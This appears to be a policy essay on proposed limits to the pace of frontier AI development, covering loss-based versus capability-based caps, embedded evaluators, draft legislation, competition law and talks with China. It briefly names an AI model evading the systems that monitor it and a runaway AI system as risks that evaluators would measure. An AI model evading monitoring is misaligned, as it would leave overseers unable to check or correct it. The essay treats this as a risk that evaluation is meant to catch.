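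Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike this measure. David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, so the second appears much closer to any limit. However, Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared test for all developers.

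The first objection is the most convincing. It does not require trusting Anthropic's account of its own models, because the loss figures for GPT-4o and o3 come from OpenAI. But it shows only that a limit on loss is incomplete. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues concluded that even a simple cap on loss would do more good than harm.

They worried more that researchers would go on finding better training methods during the pause, which the cap stopped them from using. If someone stole those methods, or the cap ended, capabilities could jump. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised a similar problem, that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train models. The same objection applies to Anthropic's own six-week delay in pretraining, since its research continued.

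### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements:

- the capability of the finished model, using something like the Epoch index
- whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

A capability score is harder to cheat on than loss, because a developer that wanted a lower score would have to make its product worse or lie about it. But a company gets the score only after it has built the model, and the score depends on how testers run the model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. Tests also stop being informative when models do too well on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most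 relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Pachocki and Kaplan agree more than their exchange suggests. Both want several measurements, and both accept that developers should not let AI improve itself without human oversight. They could start with two limits, one on loss and one on the finished model's score, and stop at whichever they reached first. Together, these limits would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3.

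### Who would check

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted embedded evaluators, outside assessors who can in principle question staff, read internal data and test unreleased models. The accord's third layer is weaker because an outside auditor could satisfy it without such access.

Evaluators would need access to unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anyone who checked only public models would have missed the system most likely to speed up Anthropic's research. To enforce a limit on loss, evaluators would also have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train a model further to see whether its developer had hidden some of the model's ability.

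Neither company yet gives outsiders all of this. Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence, and OpenAI let Apollo's team in for only four months and restricts what it sees. A company that can end its evaluators' access could do so just as they began to suspect it of breaking a limit. Evaluators could work as inspectors only if the law guaranteed their access.

### Penalties and the proposed legislation

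Amodei's second essay outlined a law based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they sell.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Assessors would have employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to build better ones.
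5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay reported.

The fifth principle comes closest to the universal rule that Prince wanted. Blocking a model is a better penalty than a fine because it takes away what the company hoped to gain. Suppose breaking a limit would earn a developer $20 billion, and evaluators have a 50% chance of catching the violation. A fine would have to exceed $40 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It requires companies to disclose how they manage risks but does not require them to slow down.

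An outline still has to be turned into a law, and the details could make that law worse than none. When a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in October, Mowshowitz judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### What competition law allows

AI developers that agreed to slow down together would run the same legal risk that Prince saw in calling other banks. Good intentions are not a general defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court rejected this justification.

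Companies can also break the law by agreeing to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown might protect the public, whereas that agreement harmed it, but a cautious lawyer would still notice that both involve competitors agreeing to hold back a technology.

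Developers can probably share safety tests and accident reports, provided they do not also exchange prices or product plans. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. A joint promise to delay models or cap their abilities is legally much riskier. Kaplan described Pachocki's limits as something developers could adopt "individually", and a company that sets its own limit has not made an agreement with anyone. But if several companies announced the same limit after discussing it at the accord's meetings, a court might infer that they had agreed to it.

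The accord cannot exempt them from competition law. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers and state governments still could. Congress could pass an exemption. The president could also try the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection when they follow a voluntary agreement the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies, but the act is meant to increase production, so using it to slow an industry would be hard to justify. The kind of law Amodei proposes would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired.

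### Steps towards China and the G20

The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents during a state visit in September. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an attack by a runaway AI system for a deliberate one, but it would not reveal how fast either country was developing AI. A nuclear test ban soon followed the hotline of 1963, but the superpowers could detect each other's tests from a distance, while the United States and China have no comparable way to detect a training run.

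Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the talks would include the necessary governments. But the proposed topics don't include a limit on the speed of AI development, and a compact that both countries could sign might require little of them.

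### Would an American limit last?

Checking is the requirement closest to being met, at least in the United States, because outside evaluators have already worked inside two of the leading developers. Agreeing on a quantity to limit is the next closest, since the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to combine measures that the companies already use. A penalty is the furthest from being met, because the American government prefers self-policing and no authority could punish both American and Chinese developers.

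A limit that covered only American firms would use up their lead over China. The table shows how long Chinese developers would take to catch up if they kept improving at American firms' current pace.

| American developers' speed | Time to catch up if the lead is 3 months | Time to catch up if the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 8 months |
| Half of today's | 6 months | 16 months |
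| Three-quarters of today's | 12 months | 32 months |

Chinese developers would probably take longer than this, because they would have less to copy. But the government might abandon the limit well before they caught up, especially if a Chinese company released an unexpectedly good model.

A voluntary limit could collapse sooner, whatever China did, because each company would know the others could gain by secretly breaking it, as in Gan's model. A mild legal limit, with evaluators the companies could not dismiss, might last a year or two. After that, it would probably need China's agreement to continue.
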